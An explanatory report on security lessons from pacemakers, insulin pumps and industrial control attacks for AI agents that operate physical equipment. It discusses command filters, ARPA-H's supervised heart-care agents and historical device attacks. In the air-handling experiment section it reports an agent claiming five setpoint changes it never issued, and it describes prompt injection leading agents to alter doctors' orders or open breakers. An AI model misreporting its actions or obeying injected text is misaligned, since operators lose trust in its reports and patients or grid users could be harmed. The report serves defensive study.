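# Security lessons from medical devices and industrial control for AI agents that operate physical equipment

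## What does it mean to let an AI agent operate a device?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model, now usually a large language model, that chooses and carries out actions through tools with little or no human input at each step. Most agents handle information, such as by searching files, writing code or booking appointments. A few now operate equipment. Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, let agents adjust the humidity and temperature of a working air-handling plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research. In the United States, the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) is paying companies to build agents that will autonomously change heart patients' medication.

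Manufacturers have put radio and network links into pacemakers, insulin pumps and industrial controllers for decades, and there is a long public record of the accidents, attacks and rules that followed. Engineers and regulators have already faced older forms of the questions that AI agents raise: how much authority to give an agent, how a machine should fail when the agent is wrong, and who is responsible for the harm.

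Operational technology (OT) is the industry term for computers and networks that monitor or run physical processes. Its basic unit is the control loop, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A sensor measures a physical property and sends the reading to a computer called the controller. The controller compares the reading with its setpoint, or target value, and sends a correction to an actuator, a part such as a pump motor, valve or relay that acts on the physical world. Then the sensor measures again. In a factory, the controller is usually a programmable logic controller (PLC). An insulin pump that adjusts its own dosing has the same loop, with a glucose sensor, a small computer and a motor. An AI agent can leave this loop in place and change its setpoint.

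### One command, there and back

Joo and Kim's plant supplies very dry air to a test chamber. In one task, the agent had to make the air leaving the chamber slightly moister by raising its dew point from below −24 °C to between −24 and −21 °C.

The agent first needs data on the state of the plant. A language model takes in text, so some program has to translate the plant's signals into text. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a design in which a Data Observer component turns raw PLC signals into labelled events that the agents can read. Joo and Kim's agents had tools for fetching readings, along with either a long written description of the plant or more tools for looking up facts about it.

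Once the agent has decided what to do, it issues a tool call, a structured request that names a setpoint and a new value. The request goes to a command filter, a simple deterministic program between the agent and the device that rejects commands outside fixed limits. Joo and Kim's filter checks whether the run allows changes to that setpoint, whether the value is in the permitted range, and whether a person has recently written a value to the plant. It then checks the size of the step, the total change so far, and the time since the last change. If the request passes, the filter writes the new value to the PLC over the network. The PLC runs its usual control loop with the new target and drives the air handler's actuators, which include an electric humidifier and heaters.

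After a setpoint change, the filter reads the setpoint back from the PLC to confirm that the controller holds the new value. Some minutes later, the dew-point sensor shows whether the air has changed. One night, an agent first asked to change the drying rotor's setpoint, and the filter refused. Ten seconds later, the agent raised the humidity setpoint to 6% and held it there. In all eight runs of this task, the half-hour average dew point entered the band 15 to 21 minutes after the first accepted command.

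The agent's own account is a third kind of evidence, and a poor one. In one run of a second task, warming the chamber, the agent reported five setpoint changes over 3 hours and 10 minutes, four of them with read-back values, but issued no commands in that time. The agents still succeeded in 12 of 14 runs across both tasks, but the filter refused 25 of their 61 commands, 15 of them for naming a setpoint that the run did not allow. The refusals partly reflect the experiment's design, because Joo and Kim had not told the agents which setpoint they could change.

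### Safety and security

Safety is freedom from physical harm, whatever the cause, while security is protection against unauthorised access or interference. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber security agencies, make much the same distinction in their joint December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology.

Safety and security are separate properties, and a device can have only one of them. A hospital infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a vein at a set rate, is secure if it has no network connection and sits in a locked room where no outsider can interfere with it. It is still unsafe if a software fault turns 1.0 into 10 and overdoses the patient. Another pump may dose accurately for years but accept any radio command without checking who sent it. That pump is safe in ordinary use but insecure, and it stops being safe once someone sends the wrong command. Security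 can also conflict with safety, as when a password screen delays a nurse in an emergency. Under NIST's rule for operational technology (OT), a security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable.

The distinction matters more with an agent because the agent holds valid credentials. When it sends a harmful command, nobody has broken in, and every password and firewall may have worked as intended.

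Safety engineers add interlocks to equipment so that safety doesn't depend on the main controller alone. An interlock blocks a dangerous action regardless of the controller's commands. For example, an interlock on a machine guard cuts the power when someone opens the guard. Chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites typically also have a safety instrumented system, a separate set of sensors, logic and actuators used only to bring the process to a safe state. This is the state in which the process does the least harm if control is lost. NIST explains that engineers traditionally kept this system physically separate from the ordinary controls, though some newer designs let the two communicate.

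### Five degrees of access

"Operating a device" can mean anything from looking at its readings to rewriting its software. It helps to split an agent's authority into five degrees.

| Degree of access | Medical example | Industrial example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read data | Read a patient's glucose sensor | Read vibration data from a generator |
| 2. Recommend | Suggest a new dose to a doctor, who decides | Propose a repair date to the maintenance team |
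| 3. Change a setpoint within limits | Move an insulin pump's glucose target inside a range the doctor has fixed | Move an air handler's humidity setpoint between 3% and 7% |
| 4. Command the actuator | Tell the pump to deliver a dose now | Open a valve or set a heater's power |
| 5. Change the controller's program or safety limits | Raise the pump's maximum dose | Load new logic into a PLC |

Joo and Kim's agents worked at the third degree. *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes an example of the fourth, an earlier framework by Vyas and Mercangöz in which agents monitored the sensors of an industrial temperature process and adjusted actuator settings in real time. Programming tools such as the plant-aware agent for PLC programming in *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026) are moving toward the fifth. An agent that drafts a program for an engineer to test and install is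 still only recommending. If it can install the program itself, it effectively has all the lower degrees too, because the limits on a setpoint are often part of the same controller's code.

How much an AI agent may do is separate from where it runs. Industrial engineers describe location with the Purdue Model, which sorts a site's computers by their distance from the physical process. Level 0 contains the sensors and actuators, and level 1 the local controllers, such as PLCs. Level 2 supervises a single line or process and includes the operators' screens. Level 3 covers the whole site, including production management and the archive of past readings. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks. According to CISA and ASD's ACSC, predictive machine-learning models typically work at levels 0 to 3, while language models typically run at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data the plant has exported.

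A language model that sees only exported data can only read and recommend. But an agent on an office server, at level 4, can change a setpoint if it has a write path to a PLC. Joo and Kim's plant already runs its assistant on a server beside the machinery, nearer level 2 or 3.

### Why a physical action is different

When an AI agent operates a device, undoing a command does not always undo its physical effect. A company can restore a lost database from a backup, but nobody can remove a dose of insulin from the bloodstream or return spilled chemicals to the tank. Leaked medical records cannot be recalled either, though the leak does not by itself injure anyone.

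An agent's timing also has to suit the physical process. NIST puts the cycle times of control loops between milliseconds and minutes, and many loops need a response at a predictable time. Language models are too slow for the fast loops, and their response times vary, which is a good reason to leave those loops to ordinary controllers. With slow processes, an agent that expects a quick response may keep requesting changes before the first one has taken effect. The temperature in Joo and Kim's chamber had a time constant of about three hours, so a correct command showed little result at first. In one run, the agent kept requesting changes after it had used up its total allowance, and the run ended when the filter had refused five requests in a row.

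The third difference is that stopping can do harm. An office worker can restart a computer when a program misbehaves, but NIST warns that restarting an OT component is usually unacceptable and that operators often have to schedule outages days or weeks ahead. NIST gives the example of a power grid whose control centre loses its communications link. The loss of monitoring and control could force a large generator offline, and the imbalance could spread and cause a blackout that affects water treatment and pipelines. Stopping a pacemaker can similarly harm a patient whose heart depends on it. Switching off an agent is therefore harmless only if a lower-level system keeps the process running. Joo and Kim met this condition by having the PLC run the plant throughout, and their software restored the original setpoint after every run.

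### How near agents are to patients

The most ambitious medical project is ADVOCATE, which ARPA-H launched in January 2026. It aims to produce the first agent authorised by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, to give specialist heart care directly to patients. BenefitsPRO's *The Trump administration seeks to authorize generative AI* (2026) describes the work as what a cardiologist could do over the phone, such as judging whether a patient is in heart failure or increasing a drug dose. Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents* reports that the project chose a high-risk use because Haider Warraich, the cardiologist who manages it, wanted a product clearly within the FDA's authority, so that ARPA-H and the FDA could set a precedent.

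ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026) calls for proposals for an agent that a doctor will "prescribe" to a patient with heart failure or a past heart attack. The agent will read the patient's health record and wearable sensors, and will change existing prescriptions on its own for conditions such as high blood pressure and an irregular heartbeat. ARPA-H does not list commanding a pump or an implant among the agent's functions. A pharmacist has to fill a new prescription and the patient has to take it, which leaves some time for a person to notice a mistake. The agent's authority is still close to the third degree of access, because it can change a dose without a doctor approving it first.

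ARPA-H chose the teams for its heart-care AI agents in September 2026. *ARPA-H to invest $62M to build agentic AI agent for heart care* (Hughes, 2026) reported the awards on September 11. The budget is $62.7 million over four years. Atman Health, Tempus AI and UpDoc will each build a patient-facing agent. UpDoc's partners are Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, and its award is worth up to $9.2 million, according to *ARPA-H Awards UpDoc Up to $9.2M to Lead ADVOCATE Autonomous Clinical AI* (Pennic, 2026). Duke University and Kaiser Permanente will try the agents in their health systems, and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate them. An application must go to the FDA within 24 months of the award.

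Two of the three developers do not let the language model decide on its own. Atman's model reads records and talks to the patient, while a separate rule-based engine with more than 9,000 explicit clinical criteria decides on the drugs, as Hodson (2026) describes in *Atman Health Receives ARPA-H Award to Build Agentic AI for Cardiovascular Care*. UpDoc will check every proposed action against rules written by clinicians. Both designs resemble the command filter on the Korean plant.

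ARPA-H wants a supervisory agent to oversee all of these, and Stanford University will build it. It will monitor the clinical agent's inputs and outputs and decide whether each action may proceed or should go to a clinician. It will also be able to order a hard stop, switch the clinical agent to a safe mode and change its settings while it runs. ARPA-H says openly that it wants to end the practice of having a clinician approve each output. Its targets for serious errors by the clinical agent are below 5% in the first development phase and below 3% in the second. Those figures mean little without the error rate of human specialists, and ARPA-H plans a direct comparison with cardiologists. The supervisor's own target is to be right more than 95% of the time when judging whether the clinical agent is accurate, so it could meet the target and still misjudge nearly one output in twenty.

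The case for taking the risk starts with how little care many patients get now. The American College of Cardiology's *Almost Half of US Counties Have No Cardiologists* (2024) summarises a study which found that 1,454 of 3,143 US counties have no cardiologist and that 22 million people live in them. Their average round trip to the nearest cardiologist is 87 miles, compared with 16 miles for people elsewhere. Warraich was the study's senior author, so the programme and its main statistic share a source. Heart failure needs four classes of drug, which doctors introduce and increase over months while checking blood pressure and kidney function. Hodson reports that in major patient registries only about 1% of eligible patients were on target doses of at least three. Rahul Deo, a co-founder of Atman, points out that one wrong adjustment can put a patient in the emergency department. A missed adjustment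 can do the same. For a patient with no specialist in reach, the fair comparison is between the agent and the care that patient gets now, and ARPA-H's planned trials will randomise patients between the two.

Hospitals, meanwhile, are adopting agents much less formally. Bettelheim (2026), in *Health care's emerging risk*, reports a survey of 250 health security and AI officials for Imprivata, a digital security company. About 28% of the organisations had agents in production, another 44% were piloting or testing new uses, and 72% of respondents said staff were deploying AI tools or agents without formal approval from the IT department. Imprivata stands to benefit from alarming results, and the question covered AI tools of every kind, probably few of which have any connection to a device such as a pump. A second survey, in TechTarget's *Healthcare embraces AI while facing an identity security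 gap*, similarly found that only about half of the organisations register and authorise AI identities separately from human ones.

In Ontario in 2024, an unapproved AI meeting assistant joined a hospital physicians' call through an old recurring invitation, transcribed the discussion of seven patients, and emailed a summary to 65 people, some of whom had left the hospital. This breached the patients' privacy but physically hurt nobody. The same carelessness could be more dangerous if an agent had wider access. An agent connected to the records system could alter a doctor's order, and an outsider could cause it to do so through prompt injection, meaning text or other content that an agent reads as data but follows as an instruction. Bettelheim adds that rural hospitals, with tight budgets and overworked staff, may need AI the most and could be especially vulnerable.

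## What did the pacemaker and insulin pump cases show?

Doctors adjust pacemakers and implanted defibrillators by radio because the alternative is surgery. A pacemaker sends small electrical pulses to a heart that beats too slowly. An implanted defibrillator can also shock the heart out of a dangerous rhythm. Clinics read and reset both with a computer called a programmer, and many implants also send data to a monitor in the patient's home. Insulin pumps have radios too, to receive readings from a glucose sensor or let the wearer order a dose with a remote control.

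The recurring weakness in these devices is poor authentication, meaning the device does not properly check who is sending a command. An outsider who exploits it gains the authority of the doctor or the patient, which can include changing settings (the third degree of access) or ordering a dose or a shock (the fourth).

### Early warnings, 2008 to 2016

In *Pacemakers and Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators*, Halperin and colleagues (2008) showed in the laboratory that they could send unauthorised radio commands to the one model of defibrillator they studied, which had been on the US market since 2003. Denning, Kohno and Fu (2008) write in *Absence Makes the Heart Grow Fonder* that such an attacker could obtain the patient's name and diagnosis, turn off the device's therapies, or set off fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping blood.

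Adding a security check to an implant is harder than adding one to a laptop, because every check uses power and replacing a flat battery means another operation. Halperin and colleagues therefore designed defences that draw their energy from the incoming radio signal, including one that alerts the patient when someone tries to connect. Doctors had already used a cruder defence in 2007, when they disabled the wireless features of Vice President Dick Cheney's implant, according to Fox Business' *Hacking Is a Risk for Pacemakers. So Is the Fix*, a Wall Street Journal report from October 2017.

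In October 2016, Animas, a Johnson & Johnson company, issued the first widely reported security warning from an insulin pump's maker. It told users of its OneTouch Ping that the pump and its remote control communicated without encryption, so someone nearby might trigger an unwanted dose. Reuters put the number of users at about 114,000 in the United States and Canada. The company called the risk extremely low and didn't recall the pump. It told worried patients that they could stop using the remote or limit the size of a dose. The dose limit is the more interesting remedy because it works no matter who sends the command or why.

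### The Abbott update in numbers

In 2017 Abbott had to fix security weaknesses in heart devices that were already implanted in patients. MedSec, a security research firm, had found the weaknesses before Abbott bought the devices' maker, St. Jude Medical. The first repair, in January 2017, was easy because it went to the transmitter in the patient's home and installed itself (Menon, 2026, *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices*).

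The pacemakers themselves needed new firmware (the software built into a device), which the FDA approved that August. According to the FDA's notice, reprinted in CenterWatch's *Abbott addresses pacemaker hacking fears*, an unauthorised person could have changed a pacemaker's settings, drained its battery or made it pace the heart wrongly. The FDA counted 465,000 affected implants in the United States. CISA's *Abbott Laboratories' Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017) gave the most serious weakness, faulty authentication, a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. CISA judged that an attacker would have to be nearby and highly skilled.

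A clinician had to install the firmware in person, holding a wand over the implant for about three minutes while the pacemaker ran in backup mode at 67 beats a minute. The update occasionally fails. The FDA's notice and Abbott's *Important Cybersecurity Advisory* (2017), a letter to doctors, give the same failure rates, which Abbott drew from earlier updates. Multiplying these rates by 465,000 gives the expected number of failures if every US patient took the update.

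| Failure during the update | Published rate | Expected among 465,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| The update does not finish and the old firmware reloads | 0.161% | about 749 |
| The pacemaker loses its programmed settings | 0.023% | about 107 |
| The pacemaker stops working completely | 0.003% | about 14 |

The last figure is 465,000 × 0.00003 = 13.95. ITPro's *Pacemakers get update after security flaw found* put the total number of vulnerable pacemakers at 750,000, which would raise the expected number of failures to about 22.

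Fourteen pacemaker failures would not necessarily kill fourteen patients. A patient whose heart beats adequately without help would need surgery to replace the device, while one who depends on every pulse could die within minutes. Abbott advised doctors to consider updating the pacemakers of dependent patients only where temporary pacing and a replacement pacemaker were ready. With that precaution, most of the fourteen patients would probably survive.

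If a harmful attack is as bad as a total failure, and the update prevents every attack, then the update is worth taking when a patient's chance of being attacked over the remaining life of the implant is above 3 in 100,000. Steven Zweibel, a heart-rhythm specialist at Hartford Hospital, told the Journal that a patient had a "one-in-a-billion chance" of being hacked. At that rate, the expected number of attacks across all 465,000 patients is 0.0005, far too few to justify fourteen failures. Neither Zweibel's hospital nor the cardiology department at NewYork-Presbyterian/Weill Cornell recommended the update. Suzanne Schwartz, who worked on device security at the FDA, called the risk of leaving the weakness in place "unacceptable" and cautioned doctors against assuming that hacking was too unlikely to matter.

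Neither side had measured the probability of an attack. Abbott could use past updates to estimate how often a new one would fail, but an attack depends on someone's decision, so its likelihood could change suddenly. Ordinary faults mostly affect one pacemaker at a time, but a working attack method, once public, would threaten every unrepaired device of the same design, and each repair would need a clinic visit. This supports the FDA's position for the population as a whole, even if Zweibel was right about a pacemaker-dependent patient in a clinic with no backup equipment.

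Later evidence on the update is mildly reassuring. By October 2017 the FDA had received at least 12 reports of malfunctions during updates, none citing serious harm. *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* cites a study in which 25% of patients received the update at their next clinic visit, with no pacing failures. This is too little evidence to revise the published rate of total failure, which is about one in 33,000 updates. The other 75% of patients left the clinic with the old firmware, which shows how slowly a repair spreads when each patient has to agree to it.

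Mulero (2018) reported in *Abbott Extends Cybersecurity Patch to Implantable Defibrillators* that Abbott extended the programme to 11 families of defibrillators in April 2018. JD Supra, a legal news site, put the number implanted at over 350,000. This time the update also dealt with a known and potentially fatal fault, in which the battery could drain suddenly and leave the device unable to pace or shock. The new firmware made the implant vibrate if it detected rapid drain, so these patients had a reason to update even if no one ever attacked their devices. Abbott offered to switch off the radio link on devices that could not take the update.

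### Medtronic's devices, 2018 to 2022

Medtronic's notices show what a manufacturer does when it has no update to offer, or none yet. In October 2018, the weakness was that clinics' programmers did not verify their connection before downloading software from Medtronic's network. Medtronic issued an update that blocked the programmers from that network, but its representatives could still bring new software to clinics on a USB drive.

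In March 2019 the FDA warned about the radio link that connected Medtronic's implanted defibrillators to programmers and home monitors. According to Menon's summary, the link had no encryption, authentication or authorisation, so an outsider could intercept or alter data sent over it. The Minneapolis *Star Tribune* reported that the weakness affected as many as 750,000 devices. The FDA still told patients to keep using their defibrillators, to accept home monitors only from their healthcare providers, and to leave clinical programmers on well-managed networks. Continued use makes sense because an insecure defibrillator is much safer than none for someone with a dangerous heart rhythm.

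An insulin pump is outside the body, so a patient can replace it without surgery. On June 27, 2019, Medtronic recalled its MiniMed 508 and many of its MiniMed Paradigm pumps. Klonoff and Han (2019) called this the first recall of a diabetes device because of cybersecurity risks. According to the FDA's *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* (2019), a stranger nearby could connect to a pump by radio and make it deliver too much insulin or stop delivery. Too much insulin causes low blood sugar, which can lead to unconsciousness, while too little can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Medtronic could not fix the flaw with an update, so it offered patients replacement pumps.

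Medtronic had trouble finding the pumps. 24x7, a trade magazine for people who maintain medical equipment, reported that the company had identified 4,000 US patients who might be using one and was asking its distributors to help find more. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Medtronic MiniMed Paradigm Model MMT523 Insulin Pump* (2020) lists 23,221 units for that one model. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because many of those units were probably no longer in use by 2019, but Medtronic evidently did not know where all its working pumps were. It wrote to customers again in January 2023, three and a half years after the recall began, and the FDA's record still lists the recall as open.

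The next notice, in September 2022, covered the MiniMed 600 series, which includes the 630G and 670G. A weakness in the pumps' communication protocol could again lead to too much or too little insulin. But an attacker could gain access only while the pump was pairing (first linking up) with another part of the system, such as its glucose sensor. The older pumps had no such restriction. The FDA's summary does not give the number of affected pumps. Patients did not have to return their pumps. Medical Xpress' *FDA warns of cybersecurity risk with certain Medtronic insulin pumps* (2022) relays Medtronic's advice to pair devices in a private place, turn off remote dosing, and never confirm a remote request that the patient or carer did not start. Medtronic had shipped the pumps with remote dosing turned on, so patients had the most exposed setting unless they changed it.

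### Two notices from 2025

CISA's *Medtronic MyCareLink Patient Monitor* (2025) describes weaknesses in the bedside box that relays data from a patient's heart implant. The weaknesses were basic, including a built-in account with an empty password, but an attacker would need physical access to the monitor to exploit them. Medtronic began sending out fixes in June 2025, and a monitor installs them automatically if it has power and an internet connection. Parts of a medical system that don't keep anyone alive are much easier to repair, and here no patient has to decide whether to accept three minutes in backup mode to get the fix.

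The other notice was far more serious. In October 2025 Abiomed, another Johnson & Johnson company, warned hospitals about every model of its Automated Impella Controller, the console that runs a small pump placed inside a failing heart. An attacker with network or physical access could cause a loss of control or stop the pump, and the FDA's *Alert* put the correction in its most serious class of recall. While Abiomed worked on a security update, it arranged to take the consoles off the network, and hospitals could keep using them. This remedy was available only because the controller can run the pump without a network. Similarly, an AI agent can be switched off safely only if the equipment it operates can run without it.

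### Locking out attackers but not doctors

A woman with an implanted defibrillator might collapse far from her own clinic, and emergency staff might need to read the implant or change its settings at once. If the implant accepts commands only from people who hold a secret key, and the key is at her clinic, the protection against attackers also locks out the staff. If it accepts commands from any programming device, the staff can help her, but anyone else with the right equipment can harm her. Authentication alone cannot solve this problem, because neither the emergency staff nor an attacker would have credentials.

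Denning and colleagues proposed the Cloaker, a device that the patient wears outside the body. While she wears it, the implant ignores commands from strangers. When someone removes it, the implant accepts those commands, so a paramedic needs no password. The implant is also unprotected whenever the patient forgets the Cloaker or a thief takes it. Denning and colleagues accepted this risk because an implant that wrongly blocks a doctor in an emergency may kill the patient, while one that is briefly unprotected will usually not be attacked.

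Abbott's 2017 pacemaker update requires any device that tries to communicate with the implant to provide authorisation, which Abbott's own programmers and home transmitters supply. A hospital with the right programmer can therefore treat a patient it has never seen before. This is weaker protection than a personal key, because it depends on who can get hold of a programmer, but it is much more practical in an emergency.

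A third approach is to require physical proximity. The wand that installs Abbott's update has to stay over the patient's chest throughout the installation, which is easy for a doctor at the bedside but impossible for an attacker across the street.

The problem is milder with insulin pumps, because the wearer can usually reach the buttons. In 2019 the FDA told wearers to cancel any unintended dose immediately. This is only a partial safeguard, since the wearer may be asleep or too confused by low blood sugar to act.

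An AI agent would create a similar conflict. A hospital that restricts a pump to commands from an authorised agent also has to let a nurse take over when the agent is wrong, offline or locked out, and the nurse should not need the agent's permission.

### Patients who built their own systems

Old Medtronic pumps accepted unofficial commands, which exposed them to attack but also let patients automate their own treatment. People with type 1 diabetes and their families, including Dana Lewis and Scott Leibrand in Seattle, began doing this around 2013. No company in the United States yet sold a pump that continually adjusted its background insulin both up and down. In 2015 Lewis, Leibrand and others published OpenAPS (Open Artificial Pancreas System), a design that other patients could build themselves.

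The system added a small computer outside the pump that read the glucose sensor every few minutes, predicted the patient's blood sugar, and sent the pump a new insulin delivery rate. The designers assumed the computer would sometimes fail, so it sent only temporary rates, which typically expired after about half an hour. If the computer crashed or the radio link dropped, the pump went back to the steady rate that the patient and doctor had already programmed. The pump's own maximum limits still applied.

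In May 2019 the FDA warned patients against unauthorised diabetes devices after one user received an insulin overdose and needed medical treatment. In its recall notice a month later, it advised owners of the old MiniMed pumps to connect them only to other Medtronic devices and software. For OpenAPS users, following that advice meant giving up their treatment. These patients wanted the pumps for the openness that Medtronic was trying to eliminate, which may help to explain why some stayed in use.

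A randomised trial in New Zealand, known as CREATE, tested whether patient-built software could treat diabetes well. Burnside and colleagues (2022) reported the results in *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes*. They assigned 44 people to an open-source automated system and 53 to a glucose sensor and an insulin pump without automation. Participants were aged 7 to 70. The main measure was the share of time that a person's blood sugar was between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre during the last two weeks of the 24-week trial.

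The share of time spent in the target range rose from 61.2% to 71.2% in the automated group and fell from 57.7% to 54.5% in the comparison group. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, or about 3 hours and 20 minutes a day. Nobody in either group had severe low blood sugar or ketoacidosis, though two people left the automated group because of connection problems.

This is good evidence that the dosing software worked, but not that the old pumps were safe, because the trial used the OpenAPS algorithm in a phone app with a newer pump from a different manufacturer. The trial was also too small, with 97 people over six months, to reveal a rare overdose. The comparison group had no automation, so the trial does not show whether open-source software is better than a commercial automated system.

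But outside software gave the patients in the trial better control of their diabetes, which is a reason not to restrict a pump to commands from its maker's products. A pump can check that a command comes from software its owner has approved, whichever company made it, and the FDA now has rules for pumps designed to work this way. This is the closest precedent in medicine for an AI agent, because software from outside the manufacturer changes the dose many times a day while the pump keeps its own limits and a treatment plan to fall back on.

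### What is known about harm

No public record shows that an attacker has injured a patient through a pacemaker, a defibrillator or an insulin pump. The FDA's *Cybersecurity* page lists the agency's alerts from 2013 to January 2025. For all of them, the FDA says it knows of no injury or death from a cybersecurity incident, and knows of no one deliberately targeting a device in clinical use. Abiomed had no reports of attacks or harm when it issued its warning in October 2025.

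An attack on an insulin pump could be hard to recognise. A malicious overdose causes the same low blood sugar as miscounting the carbohydrates in a meal, and an emergency doctor has little reason to suspect a radio attack. A few attacks could therefore have gone unnoticed, but probably not a large number, because many researchers and regulators have been watching these devices since 2008.

Menon's study of the FDA's alerts is more alarming. Menon counted 18 alerts, classed 17 as high severity, and found that the number rose from 4 in 2013–2017 to 14 in 2018–2025. These alerts cover weaknesses that somebody found and reported, and more searching produces more reports. The second period is also longer, and the FDA's list has no alerts for 2023 or 2024. The list is incomplete, since it omits the Animas warning. The severity ratings reflect what an attacker might do after getting in, and we can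 infer little from them about how likely anyone is to try.

Ordinary faults have done far more damage than attacks. In November 2026 the FDA announced a recall of certain Tandem Mobi insulin pumps, which can stop delivering insulin because of a false blockage alarm. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) reports 1,248 serious injuries linked to that problem. Based on this record, a hospital that connects an agent to a pump should expect more trouble from mistakes than from attacks, although an agent that reads outside text could give attackers a route that did not exist when most of these pumps were designed.

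### Planning for a long life

The manufacturers' worst problems came from decisions they had made years before anyone reported a weakness. The MiniMed 508 could not accept a security update, so the only complete remedy in 2019 was to replace the pump. In 2021, researchers found 13 weaknesses in Fresenius Kabi's hospital infusion system. Software updates fixed most of the components, but about 1,200 pumps needed new hardware. A manufacturer that wants to repair devices in use has to build them from the start with a way to deliver new software, a way to verify that it is genuine, and a basic mode that keeps the patient alive during installation.

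Since March 2023, US law has required makers of connected medical devices to plan for this before selling new ones. The requirement does little for devices that hospitals and patients already own. A pump can keep working mechanically long after its security is obsolete, so its owner may see no reason to replace it.

AI models change every few months, while an implant may stay in the body for a decade, so it would be unwise to put a language model inside the implant or make the implant's security depend on one. It is better to run the agent outside the device, where its developer can replace it without changing the part that keeps the patient alive. The device then needs only a few permanent abilities: to check that a command comes from an approved sender, to refuse a dose above its limit, to let a clinician take over, and to keep working if commands stop.

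Authentication would have stopped the outsiders that Medtronic and Abbott worried about, but it wouldn't stop an agent, which holds valid credentials. The dose limit on the Animas pump may therefore be the more useful precedent. Authentication still matters for old pumps that accept commands from anyone, because a person nearby could send one a command directly, even if the hospital has secured its agent.

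## What did attacks on industrial control systems show?

Unlike pacemakers and insulin pumps, industrial equipment has a long record of damaging attacks. Since about 2009, attackers have wrecked centrifuges, blacked out parts of Ukraine, cut off heating in winter and stopped water pumps. As far as anyone has reported, none of the attacks in this table killed anyone, and essential services were mostly back within two days.

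| When and where | Physical effect | What limited the damage |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–2010, Natanz, Iran (Stuxnet) | About 1,000 uranium centrifuges broke, by an outside estimate | Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium |
| December 2015, Ukraine | About 225,000 electricity customers lost power for up to six hours | Crews closed the circuit breakers by hand |
| December 2016, Kyiv | Part of the city lost power for about an hour | Crews restored the substation by hand |
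| August 2017, Saudi Arabia (Triton) | A petrochemical plant shut down | An error in the attackers' code made the safety system stop the plant |
| November 2023, Aliquippa, Pennsylvania | One water-pressure station lost automatic control | Staff ran it by hand |
| January 2024, Lviv, Ukraine | More than 600 apartment buildings lost heating for almost two days | Engineers repaired the heating system |
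| December 2025, Poland | At least 30 wind and solar farms lost remote control, and a turbine stopped at a heating plant | The farms kept generating, and the plant's operators reloaded saved programs |
| July 2026, United States | Water utilities in at least seven states reported incidents, some with lost pressure or flooding | Stored water and manual operation |

The Natanz figure is the least certain. Iran has admitted only to problems with a limited number of centrifuges. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, based its estimate on international inspectors' records of the centrifuges Iran took out of service, and some of those machines may have failed for ordinary reasons.

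### Valid commands from the wrong people

On December 23, 2015, operators at a Ukrainian electricity company watched a cursor move across their screen and open circuit breakers, the large switches that connect parts of the grid. The attackers had stolen staff logins months earlier and used the remote-control systems that three regional companies had set up for their own engineers. Opening a breaker is an everyday command, and the equipment carried it out correctly. McLaughlin (2026) says in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* that Russia was behind the attacks on Ukraine's grid that began that year.

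In 2016 the attackers used malicious software to send the switching commands automatically at a transmission substation near Kyiv. The blackout was shorter, but Dragos, an industrial security company, later concluded that the attackers had also tried to disable the relays that protect the equipment from electrical faults. If they had succeeded, engineers who hurried to restore power by hand could have damaged the substation.

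An AI agent with a valid login could open the same breakers after misreading a report or following a prompt injection. Checking the login is not enough to establish that the command is safe, because safety depends on the state of the grid at that moment, such as whether a repair crew is working on the line.

### Why a controller obeys

Many industrial controllers do not require a login. They receive commands through industrial protocols, which are standard message formats for control equipment. Engineers designed many of these protocols decades ago for cables inside a single plant, where anyone able to send a message was already on the site. A typical message specifies a device, an action and a value. The controller checks that the message arrived intact and that it supports the action, then carries it out. The format has no way to prove who sent the message, so an intruder's command can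 look identical to one from the control room. Security engineers call such protocols insecure by design, because equipment that accepts an intruder's command is working as its makers intended.

The designers' assumption failed when companies connected their plants to office networks, mobile links and the internet. The Hacker News' *Iran-Linked Hackers Escalate Campaign Targeting U.S. and U.K. Water and Energy Systems* (2026) describes a campaign that ran from February 2025 to August 2026. The attackers mostly reached exposed PLCs through legitimate industrial protocols, which helped them avoid notice. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, attributes the campaign to a group that also attacked American water systems in 2023.

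Newer protocols can check the sender, but only if the devices at both ends support them, and few plants replace all their equipment at once. Plant operators also worry, as the cardiologists do, that a missing key will lock out the person who has to act in an emergency.

A controller that cannot identify who sent a command cannot apply different rules to an AI agent and an engineer. The agent's limits must therefore be enforced by a command filter or by the controller's own program. A filter is useful only if the network blocks every other route from the agent to the controller. Blocking those routes is one purpose of the zones and conduits in IEC 62443, the international series of security standards for industrial control.

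### Default passwords and old equipment

On November 25, 2023, attackers took over a controller at a station that maintains water pressure for customers near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and put an anti-Israel message on its screen. They chose the target because it had Israeli-made parts. Controllers of this type were easy to take over because their owners had connected them to the internet and kept the manufacturer's default password. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory written with six other US agencies, reports that the campaign compromised at least 75 devices. The attackers also replaced the controllers' programs with their own, so a default password had given them the fifth and highest degree of access.

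The same weaknesses caused much wider disruption in July 2026. On July 30, the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency warned that attackers were remotely changing controllers' settings so that water utilities could no longer monitor or control their equipment (The Hacker News, 2026). *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) reports that attackers hit over 100 internet-exposed water systems that month. According to CISA (2026), the attacks led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation.

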